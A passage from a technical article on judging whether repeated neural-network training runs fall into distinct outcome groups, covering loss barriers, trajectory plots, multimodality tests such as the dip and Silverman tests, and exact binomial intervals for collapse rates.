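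Two genuine attractors in weight space can produce identical behaviour. For example, suppose a network computes w₂·w₁·x and should return x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this perfectly. Noise-free descent ends on the branch of solutions that contains (1, 1) if w₁ + w₂ starts above zero, and on the other branch if it starts below zero. The line w₁ + w₂ = 0 is therefore a separatrix, but no test of the outputs could distinguish the two outcomes. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result for larger linear networks, where reordering the hidden units can connect parts of the zero-loss set that were otherwise disconnected.

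The absence of a loss barrier between two networks also doesn't show that they behave the same way. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that networks along a low-loss curve are different functions and make different predictions on test data.

The useful comparison is between loss barriers separating runs with the same outcome and loss barriers separating runs with different outcomes. If two of three runs collapsed, there is one barrier of the first kind and two of the second. The barrier between the collapsed runs would be the smallest by chance one time in three. Four runs with each outcome are much better. Eight runs can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the barriers would match the outcomes perfectly by chance about 3% of the time.

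### Groups of models that share a strategy

The best-known case in which barriers did match behaviour is in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). It compared 100 versions of the language model BERT trained on MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), 100 trained on QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing) and 48 trained on CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). Within each task, the versions differed only in the data order and, for two of the three tasks, the initial weights of the final layer.

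For each pair, they measured the loss on 512 examples at every tenth of the line between the two models. They took the largest barrier on any stretch of that line, which they call the convexity gap. This catches a hill that the ordinary barrier can miss if the loss elsewhere on the line dips below both ends. They sorted the models into two groups by these gaps and compared the groups on diagnostic tests, which contain examples where common shortcuts give the wrong answer.

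| Task | Models | Ordinary test, larger and smaller group | Diagnostic test, larger and smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100 | 84.4% and 83.9% accuracy | 30.1% and 9.6% accuracy |
| QQP | 100 | 0.879 and 0.872 (F1 score) | 0.436 and 0.424 (F1 score) |
| CoLA | 48 | 0.601 and 0.600 (correlation) | 0.537 and 0.576 (correlation) |

The MNLI result is the most striking. Its diagnostic test uses sentence pairs in which the second sentence shares the first's words but does not follow from it, such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the dog was scared by the cat". A model that relies only on shared words fails on nearly all of these pairs. The smaller group, with 12 models, behaved much like this, while the larger group seemed to use sentence structure. Ordinary test accuracy would hardly have revealed the difference. No model changed groups when the number of examples used to measure the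 gaps was halved.

This is much stronger evidence than a single barrier, because many models fall into groups and the groups also differ on an independent test. It is still weaker than the two-basin picture suggests, because the groups' diagnostic scores overlap. The best model in the smaller group scored about 16%, and if scores in the larger group were roughly normal, eight or nine of its 88 models would fall below that. Models near the border between the groups also had intermediate scores. Even the larger group scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so its models often relied on shared words too.

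The evidence from the other tasks is less convincing. On CoLA, the smaller "group" was a single model. The two QQP groups differed by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test, and the ordinary test separated them better relative to the spread within the larger group. Juneja and colleagues accept that the diagnostic test may not capture the real difference between the QQP groups. They also found that plain Euclidean distance produced strong groups that predicted the diagnostic scores, so the link between groups and scores may not depend on the barriers.

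The groups also depended on the model and the training method. When Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer alone before the rest of the network, the barriers shrank and the clear grouping disappeared. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but with longer pretraining, showed no clear groups either, though they report that its barriers were about the same size as BERT's. Those barriers count against the forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM*, which infers from the missing groups that RoBERTa models are not disconnected from each other.

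Kwok and colleagues later found that more pretraining does not reliably remove barriers. They fine-tuned BERT models from three stages of pretraining, and the barriers were largest at the final stage for two tasks, one of which was a sentence-inference task like MNLI. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on mathematics problems. These experiments compared pairs of copies and did not sort models by strategy, so they confirm that fine-tuning can produce barriers but do not show whether the barriers separate groups with different strategies.

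### Comparing outputs and internal representations

A researcher can avoid the problem of equivalent weights by comparing what the networks do on the same inputs. Fort and colleagues count the test examples on which two classifiers give different labels, then divide by the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For error rates p and q and K classes, that share is

Z = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) + pq(K − 2)/(K − 1).

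Two classifiers that each get 10% of images wrong in a ten-class task would disagree on about 18.9% of the images if their errors were unrelated. This is Z, and it corresponds to a distance of 1. If they disagree on 9.4% of the images, their distance is about 0.5.

This comparison can also separate runs with the same score. Two collapsed classifiers that always give one label each score about 10% on ten equally common classes. They agree on every image if they give the same label and on none if they give different labels, a difference that is lost if both are simply counted as collapsed.

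Other measures compare the networks' internal activity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) records the activations of a layer in each network for the same set of inputs. With X and Y as the two tables of activations, one row per input and each column shifted to a mean of zero, its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two layers represent the inputs in the same way up to rotation and overall scale, and reordering the units does not change it. Kwok and colleagues convert this value to an angle, from 0 for identical representations to π/2 for unrelated ones. In their image classifiers, larger angles went with larger barriers. Even networks with no barrier between them had an angle above zero, so these measures need a baseline from successful runs too.

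### Trajectories that look structured

Papers sometimes support claims about basins with a plot of training paths. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the saved weights vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the weights along the first two directions shows a training path as a two-dimensional curve, even when the network has millions of weights.

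Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what this plot looks like for a random walk. In the limit of many steps and many more dimensions than steps, component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A plot that captures most of the variance in two dimensions is therefore not evidence of simple dynamics. The position along component k after t of n steps follows cos(πkt/n), so the first two components together trace a parabola and other pairs trace looping Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

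A cosine is flat at both ends, so the plotted point slows down near the end of the walk. This slowing looks like a run settling into an attractor, but the walk's steps are as large and as random at the end as at the beginning.

Plotting two runs together is even riskier. Suppose two independent random walks leave the same starting point. Tracing the first back to the start and then following the second gives one longer random walk, so the same formula applies. The first component puts the two end points at opposite extremes and the shared start in the middle. The plot looks like two runs leaving a separatrix for different attractors, although neither walk has an attractor. Three such walks would spread towards the corners of a triangle.

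Plots of real training can look like those of a random walk, even though training is not a pure random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a ResNet on ImageNet for 150,000 steps and plotted 1,500 consecutive steps from the beginning, middle and end. The paths closely resembled those of a random walk, though less so later in training. The main difference was extra variance along the first principal component, which suggests steady drift in one direction.

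One control is to make the same plot from simulated random walks with the same number of runs, saved points and step sizes as the real training. Another is to randomly flip the sign of each real change between saved points and add the changes up again, which preserves the step sizes but removes any consistent direction. Shuffling the order of the changes only tests whether the shape of the path is meaningful. It is less useful for comparing outcomes, because each run still ends in the same place. Since real runs drift, researchers should also plot several successful runs together. If these separate as clearly as a successful run and a failed one, the separation is not evidence of two outcomes.

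Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours from the full space. They preserve larger distances less well, so the width of a gap in the plot means little. With a small neighbourhood setting, t-SNE can split a single cloud of random points into apparent clusters.

Plots based on nearest neighbours are especially likely to show false groups when they include whole training paths. After 100 unit steps from a shared start, two random walks are about √200, or 14, units apart, while neighbouring points on one walk are only 1 unit apart. Nearly every point's closest neighbours therefore belong to its own run, and each run tends to form its own island. Simulated random walks are again a suitable control, plotted with several neighbourhood settings and several random starts of the plotting method. For a plot of final models only, one can shuffle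 the values of each weight or feature separately across the models, which keeps the range of every feature but breaks up any combinations that define a group. If the islands are as clear in the shuffled data as in the real data, the plot is no evidence that the runs form groups.

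## Testing whether outcomes form separate groups

If three runs of the same configuration score 50%, 55% and 80%, the gaps between neighboring scores are 5 and 25 points. Gaps this uneven are common even when all the scores come from one smooth distribution, so they don't by themselves show that the runs fall into separate failure and success modes.

### What three runs can show

Take three scores drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Once we know the lowest and the highest, the middle score is equally likely to lie anywhere between them. The larger gap is at least k times the smaller if the smaller takes up no more than 1/(k + 1) of the range. Since the middle score can be that close to either end, the probability is

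2/(k + 1).

If three runs are drawn from a uniform distribution, the larger gap between neighboring results is at least five times the smaller one third of the time, as in 50, 55, 80. For that probability to fall to 5%, the larger gap would have to be at least 39 times the smaller. Other distributions also produce fivefold gaps often, about 30% of the time for a normal distribution and about 38% for an exponential one, which has a long tail on one side.

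The formula assumes that scores can take any value. If two runs both score exactly 0%, the gap between them is zero and the ratio is infinite, but the runs may tie only because scores can't go below 0%.

A result from three runs is therefore best treated as a reason to do more runs. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) calls a pattern that appeared in two of three seeds "ambiguous" and specifies in advance how many of five seeds must show it to count as confirmation.

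A single large gap between scores is stronger evidence of separate groups when there are more runs. If n scores are drawn from a uniform distribution, the probability that the largest gap covers at least a share x of their range is (n − 1)(1 − x)ⁿ⁻². This formula is exact when x is at least one half and stays very accurate somewhat below that. The largest gap is significant at the 5% level if it covers at least about 77% of the range for five runs, 48% for ten and 28% for twenty.

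Ruling out a uniform distribution doesn't establish that there are two groups. Among the eight language models in *Through the Looking Glass*, the largest gap between perplexities took up 74% of their range. Scores drawn from a uniform distribution would have a gap that large about 0.2% of the time. But an exponential distribution, which has only one peak, would produce a gap that large just below the top score about 4% of the time. The gap also separates only one model from the other seven. It seems sensible to require at least two runs on each side of a gap, and preferably more.

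### Clustering algorithms always find groups

Some researchers run a clustering algorithm on the scores and report the groups it returns. The most common choice, k-means, divides the runs into a requested number of groups so that the scores within each group vary as little as possible. If the researcher requests two groups, k-means returns two, regardless of how the scores are distributed.

Splitting outcomes into two groups can account for much of their variance even when they all come from a single-peaked or uniform distribution. If we cut a normal distribution with standard deviation σ at its mean, the averages of the two halves lie √(2/π)σ, or about 0.80σ, above and below the overall mean. The variance between the halves is therefore (2/π)σ², or about 64% of the total variance. For a uniform distribution, the share is 75%.

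With three runs, the best split into two groups always explains at least 75% of the variance in scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 reach 75% even though they are evenly spaced, and scores with gaps in the ratio 5 to 1 reach 98%.

A significance test between the groups doesn't help, because the algorithm splits the outcomes so that the groups differ. If we draw 20 scores from one normal distribution and split them at the mean, a t-test between the halves gives a statistic of about 6 and a p-value of around 0.00001. A valid test has to compare the result with what the same procedure finds in data that have only one group.

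### Two groups need not make two peaks

Most of the formal tests look for a second peak in the distribution of scores. This is a stricter requirement than the existence of two groups. Suppose half the runs come from a normal distribution with mean −a and half from one with mean +a, both with a standard deviation of 1. At the midpoint, the curvature of the combined density is

f″(0) = (a² − 1)φ(a),

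where φ is the standard normal density. If a is above 1, the curvature is positive and the midpoint is a valley between two peaks. If a is below 1, the midpoint is the top of a single peak. Two equal normal groups therefore show two peaks only when their means differ by more than two standard deviations.

The valley between the peaks is shallow at first. The density at the midpoint is 87% of the peak density at a separation of 2.5 standard deviations, 64% at 3, and 27% at 4.

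Groups of unequal width need to be further apart to show up as two peaks. In *Evaluating Spacing Tests of Multi-Modality* (Kreider, 2026), the means of two groups were three of the first group's standard deviations apart, and the second peak disappeared once the second group was 1.7 times as wide as the first. This matters for training runs because collapsed runs often have nearly identical scores, while the scores of working runs vary. Finding only one peak therefore doesn't show that all the runs behave alike.

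### The dip test

Hartigan's dip test measures how far a sample is from the closest distribution with one peak. It works in four steps.

1. Sort the scores and plot, for each value x, the share of runs that scored x or less. This gives a staircase from 0 to 1, written Fₙ(x).
2. Consider all the smooth alternatives with one peak. Their cumulative curves get steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.
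3. Find the curve of this kind that stays closest to the staircase. The largest vertical distance that remains is the dip, D.
4. Draw many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and compute the dip of each. The p-value is the share with a dip at least as large as D.

*critband* (2026), a Python package for such tests, gives the definition in one line:

D = inf over F in U of sup over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|,

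where U is the set of single-peaked distributions. The uniform distribution serves as the comparison because it is a hard case. According to *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018), Hartigan and Hartigan showed that in large samples it gives larger dips than any distribution whose tails fall off exponentially. This makes false alarms rare. In Kreider's simulations with 300 values, the dip test at the 5% level wrongly rejected 4.9% of uniform samples and no normal ones.

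With three runs, the dip statistic is 1/6 whatever the scores are. A single-peaked curve can have its peak in the smaller gap between scores and the remaining run in its tail, so it fits every set of three equally well. The test therefore cannot reject a single peak with so few runs.

The dip reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the runs form two tight groups of equal size. If a tight minority group contains a share p of the runs, the dip is only about p/2, no matter how far away the group is. For example, a group with 10% of the runs gives a dip of about 0.05. This makes the dip test poorly suited to detecting rare collapses, even when they are obvious in a histogram.

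### Silverman's test and excess mass

Silverman's test starts from a smoothed histogram, which we make by placing a normal curve with standard deviation h on each score and adding the curves together. With a small h the sum has many peaks, and as h grows they merge until only one is left. The smallest h that gives one peak is the critical bandwidth. By the two-standard-deviation rule above, two runs 10 points apart merge into one peak at h = 5.

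A large critical bandwidth suggests real groups, because it took heavy smoothing to merge them. To judge whether it is unusually large, we draw new samples from the smoothed one-peak curve, rescaled to keep the original variance, and find the critical bandwidth of each. The p-value is the share of these samples whose critical bandwidth is at least as large as that of the real scores.

This calibration is too cautious. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, simulated samples from ten single-peaked distributions and found that the test at the 5% level rejected a single peak in less than 1% of samples in every case. Hall and York had earlier proved that the procedure does not reproduce the right distribution and proposed a correction factor. Their version works better, but the researcher has to know in advance which interval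 to search for peaks.

A third family of tests uses excess mass, the amount of probability that lies above a chosen density level. These tests compare how much excess mass one interval can capture with how much two can. If the distribution has a deep valley, two intervals capture much more, because one interval would have to include the valley to cover both peaks. *Multimode* (2018), an R package that implements these tests, notes that the excess mass statistic for one peak is exactly twice the dip. The excess mass and dip tests differ in practice because the newer excess mass tests generate their comparison samples from a distribution that resembles the data instead of a uniform one.

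The bimodality coefficient is a much simpler statistic. It is the squared skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). Researchers often take a value above 0.555 as a sign of two peaks. *Good things peak in pairs* points out that the coefficient's probability distribution is unknown, so it gives no proper p-value. Skew can also raise the coefficient above 0.555 when there is only one peak. For example, the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom has a single peak at zero and a coefficient of 0.6.

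### Comparing one normal distribution with two

A mixture model describes the scores as coming from two normal distributions, each responsible for some share of the runs. We fit one normal distribution to the scores, then a mixture of two, and compare how probable each makes the data. The mixture always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

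BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of runs and L the highest likelihood the model can reach. The model with the lower BIC wins. One normal distribution has two parameters, its mean and standard deviation. Two normals that share a standard deviation have four, so the second group has to raise 2 ln L by more than 2 ln n.

If the true groups are equal in size and four standard deviations apart, each run adds about 0.34 on average to the mixture's gain in 2 ln L. The gain offsets the penalty for the mixture's extra parameters at about 17 runs. This takes about 67 runs at a separation of three standard deviations, and about 670 at two.

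The bootstrap is a safer way to set the threshold, especially with few runs. We fit a single normal distribution to the scores, draw perhaps 1,000 artificial samples from it, and fit both models to each sample. The p-value is the share of artificial samples in which adding a second group improves the fit at least as much as it did for the real scores. The usual chi-squared table for comparing models doesn't apply because, when there is only one group, the second mean in the mixture has no true value.

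In both versions, if the groups can have different standard deviations and two runs score exactly 0%, one group can shrink onto those runs. Its standard deviation then approaches zero and the likelihood goes to infinity. Requiring the groups to share a standard deviation prevents this unless every score is one of two values. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents it in every case.

The second problem is that the comparison assumes normal groups. Two normals can fit scores from a single skewed distribution better than one can, because two normals can imitate skew. *The Bimodality Index*, which ranks genes by how clearly the groups in a fitted mixture separate, reports almost no false positives with samples of 200 or more. But its test data came from a normal distribution, which satisfies the method's assumption. Researchers can check whether skew explains the result by repeating the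 comparison on a transformed scale, such as the logarithm of the error rate, or by including a skewed distribution among the single-group models.

### How many runs the tests need

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues also measured how often each test detects a real second peak, using 500 samples from each of several two-peaked distributions. The table shows the detection rates at the 5% level for two of these distributions, M12 (of middling difficulty) and M13 (with a small second peak).

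| Test | M12, 50 values | M12, 100 values | M13, 50 values | M13, 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 12% | 35% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Silverman's test, original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Silverman's test, Hall and York's correction | 17% | 64% | 86% | 100% |
| Excess mass, Cheng and Hall's calibration | 48% | 79% | 5% | 3% |
| Excess mass, Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues' calibration | 27% | 58% | 6% | 5% |

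A test that ignored the data and rejected at random would score 5%, so all but one of the tests did no better than chance on the small second peak. Cheng and Hall's version had strong results on M12, but it also gave false alarms in about 14% of samples of 200 from one single-peaked distribution. The dip test scored 95% with 100 values on the clearest of the two-peaked distributions.

Whether Silverman's test or the dip test is more powerful evidently depends on the shape of the distribution, and neither can be relied on to find a small group. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* says that Silverman's test is more powerful in moderate to large samples. However, in the simulations of Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues with 200 values, the original Silverman test detected the second peak of M12 in 3% of samples and the dip test in 49%. On M13, the figures were 37% for Silverman's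 test and 0% for the dip test.

The tests agree more closely with larger samples. Kreider drew 250 values from each of two normal distributions and moved the means apart. The excess mass test reliably rejected a single peak once the means were 2.7 standard deviations apart, Silverman's test at 2.8 and the dip test at 3.0. Much more data helps only modestly. In *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, the dip test needed a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations even with 31,000 values.

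These power studies begin at 50 values, more than most training experiments have. The table below gives rough estimates for smaller samples, assuming two normal groups of equal size and width. It shows how far apart the groups must be for a typical sample to reach the 5% level on the largest-gap calculation from the beginning of this section, and how far apart they must be for two groups to have a better BIC than one, on average.

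| Runs | Separation for the largest gap | Separation for BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 standard deviations | 4.4 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

At these separations, roughly half of all experiments would still miss the groups. Using more than 20 runs hardly improves the largest-gap test, because extra runs also fall into the gap. BIC does better because it assumes the shape of the groups, but it loses that advantage if the assumption is wrong.

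With 10 runs, a test can detect only groups separated by a wide gap, and 20 runs are not much better. Fifty to 100 runs can reveal groups about three to four standard deviations apart if the groups are similar in size. Before training, researchers can simulate their own case by repeatedly drawing artificial scores from two groups of the size and separation they expect, then counting how often their chosen test detects the groups.

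All of these calculations also assume that the runs are independent. This assumption failed in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of agents that write to their own memory rather than of network training. Its fifteen runs formed two groups with nothing in between, but they came from only three seeds, and runs with the same seed were alike. The paper estimates that the fifteen runs provided about as much information as four independent runs.

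The study therefore fixed its criteria in advance and made 220 further runs with 44 new seeds. Only 3.6% of them landed in the middle range, compared with the 20.6% expected from a single peak over the same range. The groups were real, but their relative sizes were very different from those in the first fifteen runs.

### When a few runs are enough

A few runs can be enough if we already know how much such runs normally vary. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The accuracies formed a single narrow peak with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and every run fell between 89.01% and 90.83%. If the same network trained in the same way reached only 85%, that single run would be about 22 standard deviations below the mean, which is enough to conclude that something different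 had happened.

Few researchers have 10,000 earlier runs, and a standard deviation estimated from a handful is very uncertain. If scores are roughly normal, a new run compared with three earlier ones has to lie 5 of their standard deviations from their mean to be surprising at the 5% level, and 11.5 at the 1% level. With ten earlier runs, the thresholds drop to 2.4 and 3.4 standard deviations.

The earlier runs must also come from the same configuration. The observed spread among Jordan's image classifiers was more than three times as large after 4 epochs of training as after 64, so judging the 4-epoch runs by the 64-epoch standard deviation would have made ordinary runs look exceptional. A single exceptional run doesn't establish a second group, because it might have had a hardware fault or failed in just one of many possible ways. Several runs that fail by the same amount and in the same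 way are better evidence.

Sometimes the limits of the scale can replace knowledge of the spread. Success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and this restricts what a distribution with one peak can do. To produce as many runs as possible at both extremes, it would have to put a share p of runs at exactly zero and spread the rest evenly up to 100%. The probability that two of four runs have a true success rate of zero and the other two are above 90% is then

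6p² × (0.1(1 − p))²,

which is at most 0.4%, at p = ½. Four runs with this outcome are therefore strong evidence against any single-peaked distribution of success rates. For three runs, two at zero and one above 90%, the limit is 4.4%, which is much less convincing.

This argument works only if the researcher chose the two end ranges before seeing the results. It also applies only to the success rate, not the underlying ability, because exact-match scoring can turn one broad group into two peaks.

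### Two clusters across hundreds of seeds

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao and colleagues, has enough runs to apply these tests. It argues that some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because training runs split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, and larger models are more likely to succeed. A researcher who trains one model of each size sees a jump when one model happens to fail and the next larger one succeeds.

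The first experiments trained small transformers from scratch to count or add, then tested them on longer problems than those in training. They used 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. The addition models were trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

The smallest models trained on addition all failed on the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high accuracy. The most common score jumped at one size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

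The same team then tested larger language models, where training hundreds of copies from scratch would have cost too much. They took two existing Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random weights, and trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set. They report 80 such restarts for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

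When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10%, the copies formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. A model that scores near 0% on four-option questions isn't giving valid answers, and Zhao and colleagues describe the lower cluster as a failure to learn the answer format. The split is therefore mainly between models that learned the format and models that didn't, and it shows little about their knowledge.

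The clusters remained when the team used negative log-likelihood, a continuous loss based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of accuracy. For the 10% mixture, the dip test on this loss gave p < 0.001. Since the dip test often misses real groups in samples of this size, this low p-value suggests a very clear separation. The loss also showed clusters among the weakest models that were not visible in accuracy.

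The ordinary training loss of the same 80 copies, by contrast, formed one smooth and nearly symmetric peak. The copies therefore did not simply divide into well-trained and badly trained models, and someone who looked only at the training loss would have seen nothing unusual.

A third experiment used 80 small models per setting, trained from scratch on the question-forming task described earlier. The three-layer models formed one group around 70% accuracy on the sentences where the two rules disagree. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so nearly every one followed one rule or the other consistently. The dip test was significant here too. Zhao and colleagues report dip tests only for the language-model losses. Their evidence for clusters in counting and addition comes from histograms and smoothed curves. Histograms are fairly reliable with 200 or more runs per size, but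 the failing cluster in the counting task was more diffuse than the one in addition.

All 80 models in the MMLU experiment inherited most of their weights from one pretrained model and had the rest reinitialised, so they are independent repetitions of the further training but not of the original pretraining. Training Qwen2.5 from scratch 80 times might produce more varied outcomes or outcomes that don't form these groups. The counting, addition and grammar experiments don't have this limitation, although their models are tiny by current standards.

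These results strongly support the second of the five claims set out at the beginning, that outcomes form separate groups, and therefore also the first, that runs differ. They do not establish the third, because each histogram shows the runs at the end of a fixed schedule, and runs that learn the same skill at random times can also produce two peaks. They also do not test whether the starting state decides the outcome, because no training state was continued several times with different later randomness. The groups exist only for certain model sizes and data mixtures, so a finding for one configuration cannot be assumed to hold for another.

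Researchers already knew that identical training could lead to different behaviour. Zhao and colleagues cite *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), in which McCoy, Min and Linzen compared 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT. The copies did about equally well on the ordinary test but generalised very differently. A wide spread like this supports only the first claim. Arguing that models like these form groups took further analysis, such as the comparison of loss barriers by Juneja and colleagues.

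### A cluster beside a continuum

Real outcomes don't always form either one group or two. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 50 seeds. Its agents move around a small grid and treat a simulated patient. The patient starts a lasting recovery when an agent visits three gene sites in a set order, with a second visit to one of them. The agents discussed here use standard Q-learning and cannot remember which sites they have visited. They store their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, so the example is about reinforcement learning more generally.

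Corazza and colleagues describe the final returns (total rewards per episode) as two groups, "a dense cluster of low returns and a broad continuum of higher returns". The first group is easy to recognise, but the second has no clear centre or lower edge. At the end of training, 16 of the 50 seeds completed the sequence in at most 15% of episodes, 25 did so in more than half, and nine fell in between. The failure rate is therefore between 32% and 50%, depending on where one draws the line between failure and success.

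The tests can give conflicting results for data like these. A mixture of two normals with different widths may fit much better than one normal, because the narrow component can cover the dense cluster and the wide one the rest. The dip test may still find no evidence of a second peak, because the scores outside the cluster may be spread too broadly to form one. It would be wrong to choose a test because its result is more interesting. A plot of all 50 scores, with a description of the cluster and the scores outside it, is more accurate than a count of successes and failures.

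## Estimating outcome rates and repeating the experiment with fresh runs

Once researchers have fixed a rule that classifies every run, for example as collapsed or working, an experiment's result is a count, such as two collapses in three runs. The outcome rate is the probability that a run under the same conditions ends in a given class. If the runs are independent and each collapses with probability p, the number of collapses in n runs follows a binomial distribution, so most of the calculations are exact even for very small samples.

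### How many runs it takes to see an outcome

If an outcome has probability p, the probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once, we need enough runs to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 5%. Seeing it twice takes more runs but is a better target, because a single odd run may have had a hardware fault.

| Outcome rate | Runs to see it at least once | Runs to see it at least twice |
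|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 13 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |

Experiments with only a few runs can miss fairly common failures. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image network, 16 times with the same settings. The best run reached 99.0% accuracy, but four runs ended below 20%. If the true failure rate is one in four, three runs would show no failures 42% of the time. Pham and colleagues also surveyed 225 papers that trained and evaluated deep learning systems, and only about a fifth used repeated identical runs to measure the variation.

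### How precisely a count fixes the rate

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of rates compatible with a count. Its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low has that probability. For two collapses in three runs, the lower end solves 3p² − 2p³ = 0.025, which gives 9%, and the upper end solves 1 − p³ = 0.025, which gives 99%. The result is therefore compatible with collapse being fairly rare or almost universal.

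| Collapses | Observed share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 5 of 8 | 63% | 24% to 91% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 4 of 16 | 25% | 7% to 52% |
| 71 of 100 | 71% | 61% to 80% |

The Wilson interval, recommended earlier for test scores, is narrower, spanning 21% to 94% when two of three runs show the outcome. The exact interval is often wider than necessary, but it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, which is a useful guarantee with so few runs.

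If none of n runs collapses, only the upper limit on the collapse rate matters. The one-sided 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 9.5% for thirty. A method that trained well in all three runs could therefore still fail more than half the time.

Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points either way takes about 100 runs, so most projects can only establish whether a failure is common or rare.

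### Comparing two conditions

Suppose two of three runs collapse with one reward and none of three collapse with another. Fisher's exact test fixes the total at two collapses in six runs and computes the probability that chance alone would place both in the first group. There are 15 possible pairs of runs that could collapse, and three of them fall entirely in the first group, so the p-value is 3/15, or 0.20. If four of six runs collapse with the first reward and none of six with the second, the p-value is 15/495, or 0.03.

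These are one-sided values, which are valid only if the researcher predicted in advance which condition would do worse. Otherwise we also have to count equally extreme results in the other direction, which doubles the two values to 0.40 and 0.06. With three runs per condition, the most extreme possible result, three collapses against none, has a one-sided p-value of exactly 0.05, so an experiment of this size can never give a p-value below 0.05, however large the true effect is.

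An experiment also needs more runs than the best case suggests. If the true collapse rates are two thirds and zero, six runs per condition give a one-sided p-value below 0.05 only 68% of the time, because at least four of the six runs in the first condition have to collapse. Detecting a drop in the collapse rate from 60% to 30% with 80% probability takes about 50 runs per condition in a two-sided test.

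Kollias and Matzakos (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem*, show that comparing single runs can mislead. They trained networks to satisfy the equations of gravity while fitting 90 noisy observations of three orbiting bodies. Several kinds of orbit fit such data. Two runs that drew their initial weights from different distributions found different kinds. In one, the bodies lay on a line, and in the other they formed an equilateral triangle. From these two runs alone, a reader could easily conclude that the choice of distribution determines the kind of orbit.

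They then trained 100 networks with each distribution, using different loss weights and a lower learning rate.

| Initial weights | Observations come from | Triangle | Line | Broucke–Hadjidemetriou–Hénon type | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Triangular orbit | 71 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Normal | Triangular orbit | 65 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Uniform | Broucke–Hadjidemetriou–Hénon orbit | 38 | 17 | 28 | 17 |

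The two distributions led to nearly the same mix of orbits. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the distribution made no difference, gave p = 0.62. Changing the observations clearly shifted the mix (p < 0.001). The larger study used different settings, so it doesn't exactly repeat the comparison between the two single runs, but it gives no reason to attribute the difference between those runs to the distribution.

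Kollias and Matzakos classified the orbits by their geometry and by comparison with catalogues of known orbits, so the boundaries between classes were independent of the results. They trained some networks for an extra 20,000 epochs because those networks needed to converge further. This is harmless if researchers choose which runs to extend by a rule fixed in advance, but it can bias the rates if they extend the runs whose outcomes look wrong.

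Testing each model on more examples can't replace extra runs. The paired bootstrap, a common way to compare two trained models, repeatedly resamples the test cases. It tests whether those two models differ, but a claim about training concerns the methods that produced them. *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Bosma, Peeters and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained with the same method that differed only by retraining. The paired bootstrap found a significant difference at the 5% level in 26 of 174 comparisons (15%).

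A permutation test avoids this problem by treating each run as one observation. It shuffles the condition labels among the runs and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. In simulations by Bosma and colleagues, it gave false alarms 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Fisher's test does the same for runs with only two classes of outcome. If two of three runs collapse in one condition and none of three collapse in the other, it gives a p-value of 0.20, no matter how many test episodes each agent faced.

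### Why averages mislead when outcomes split

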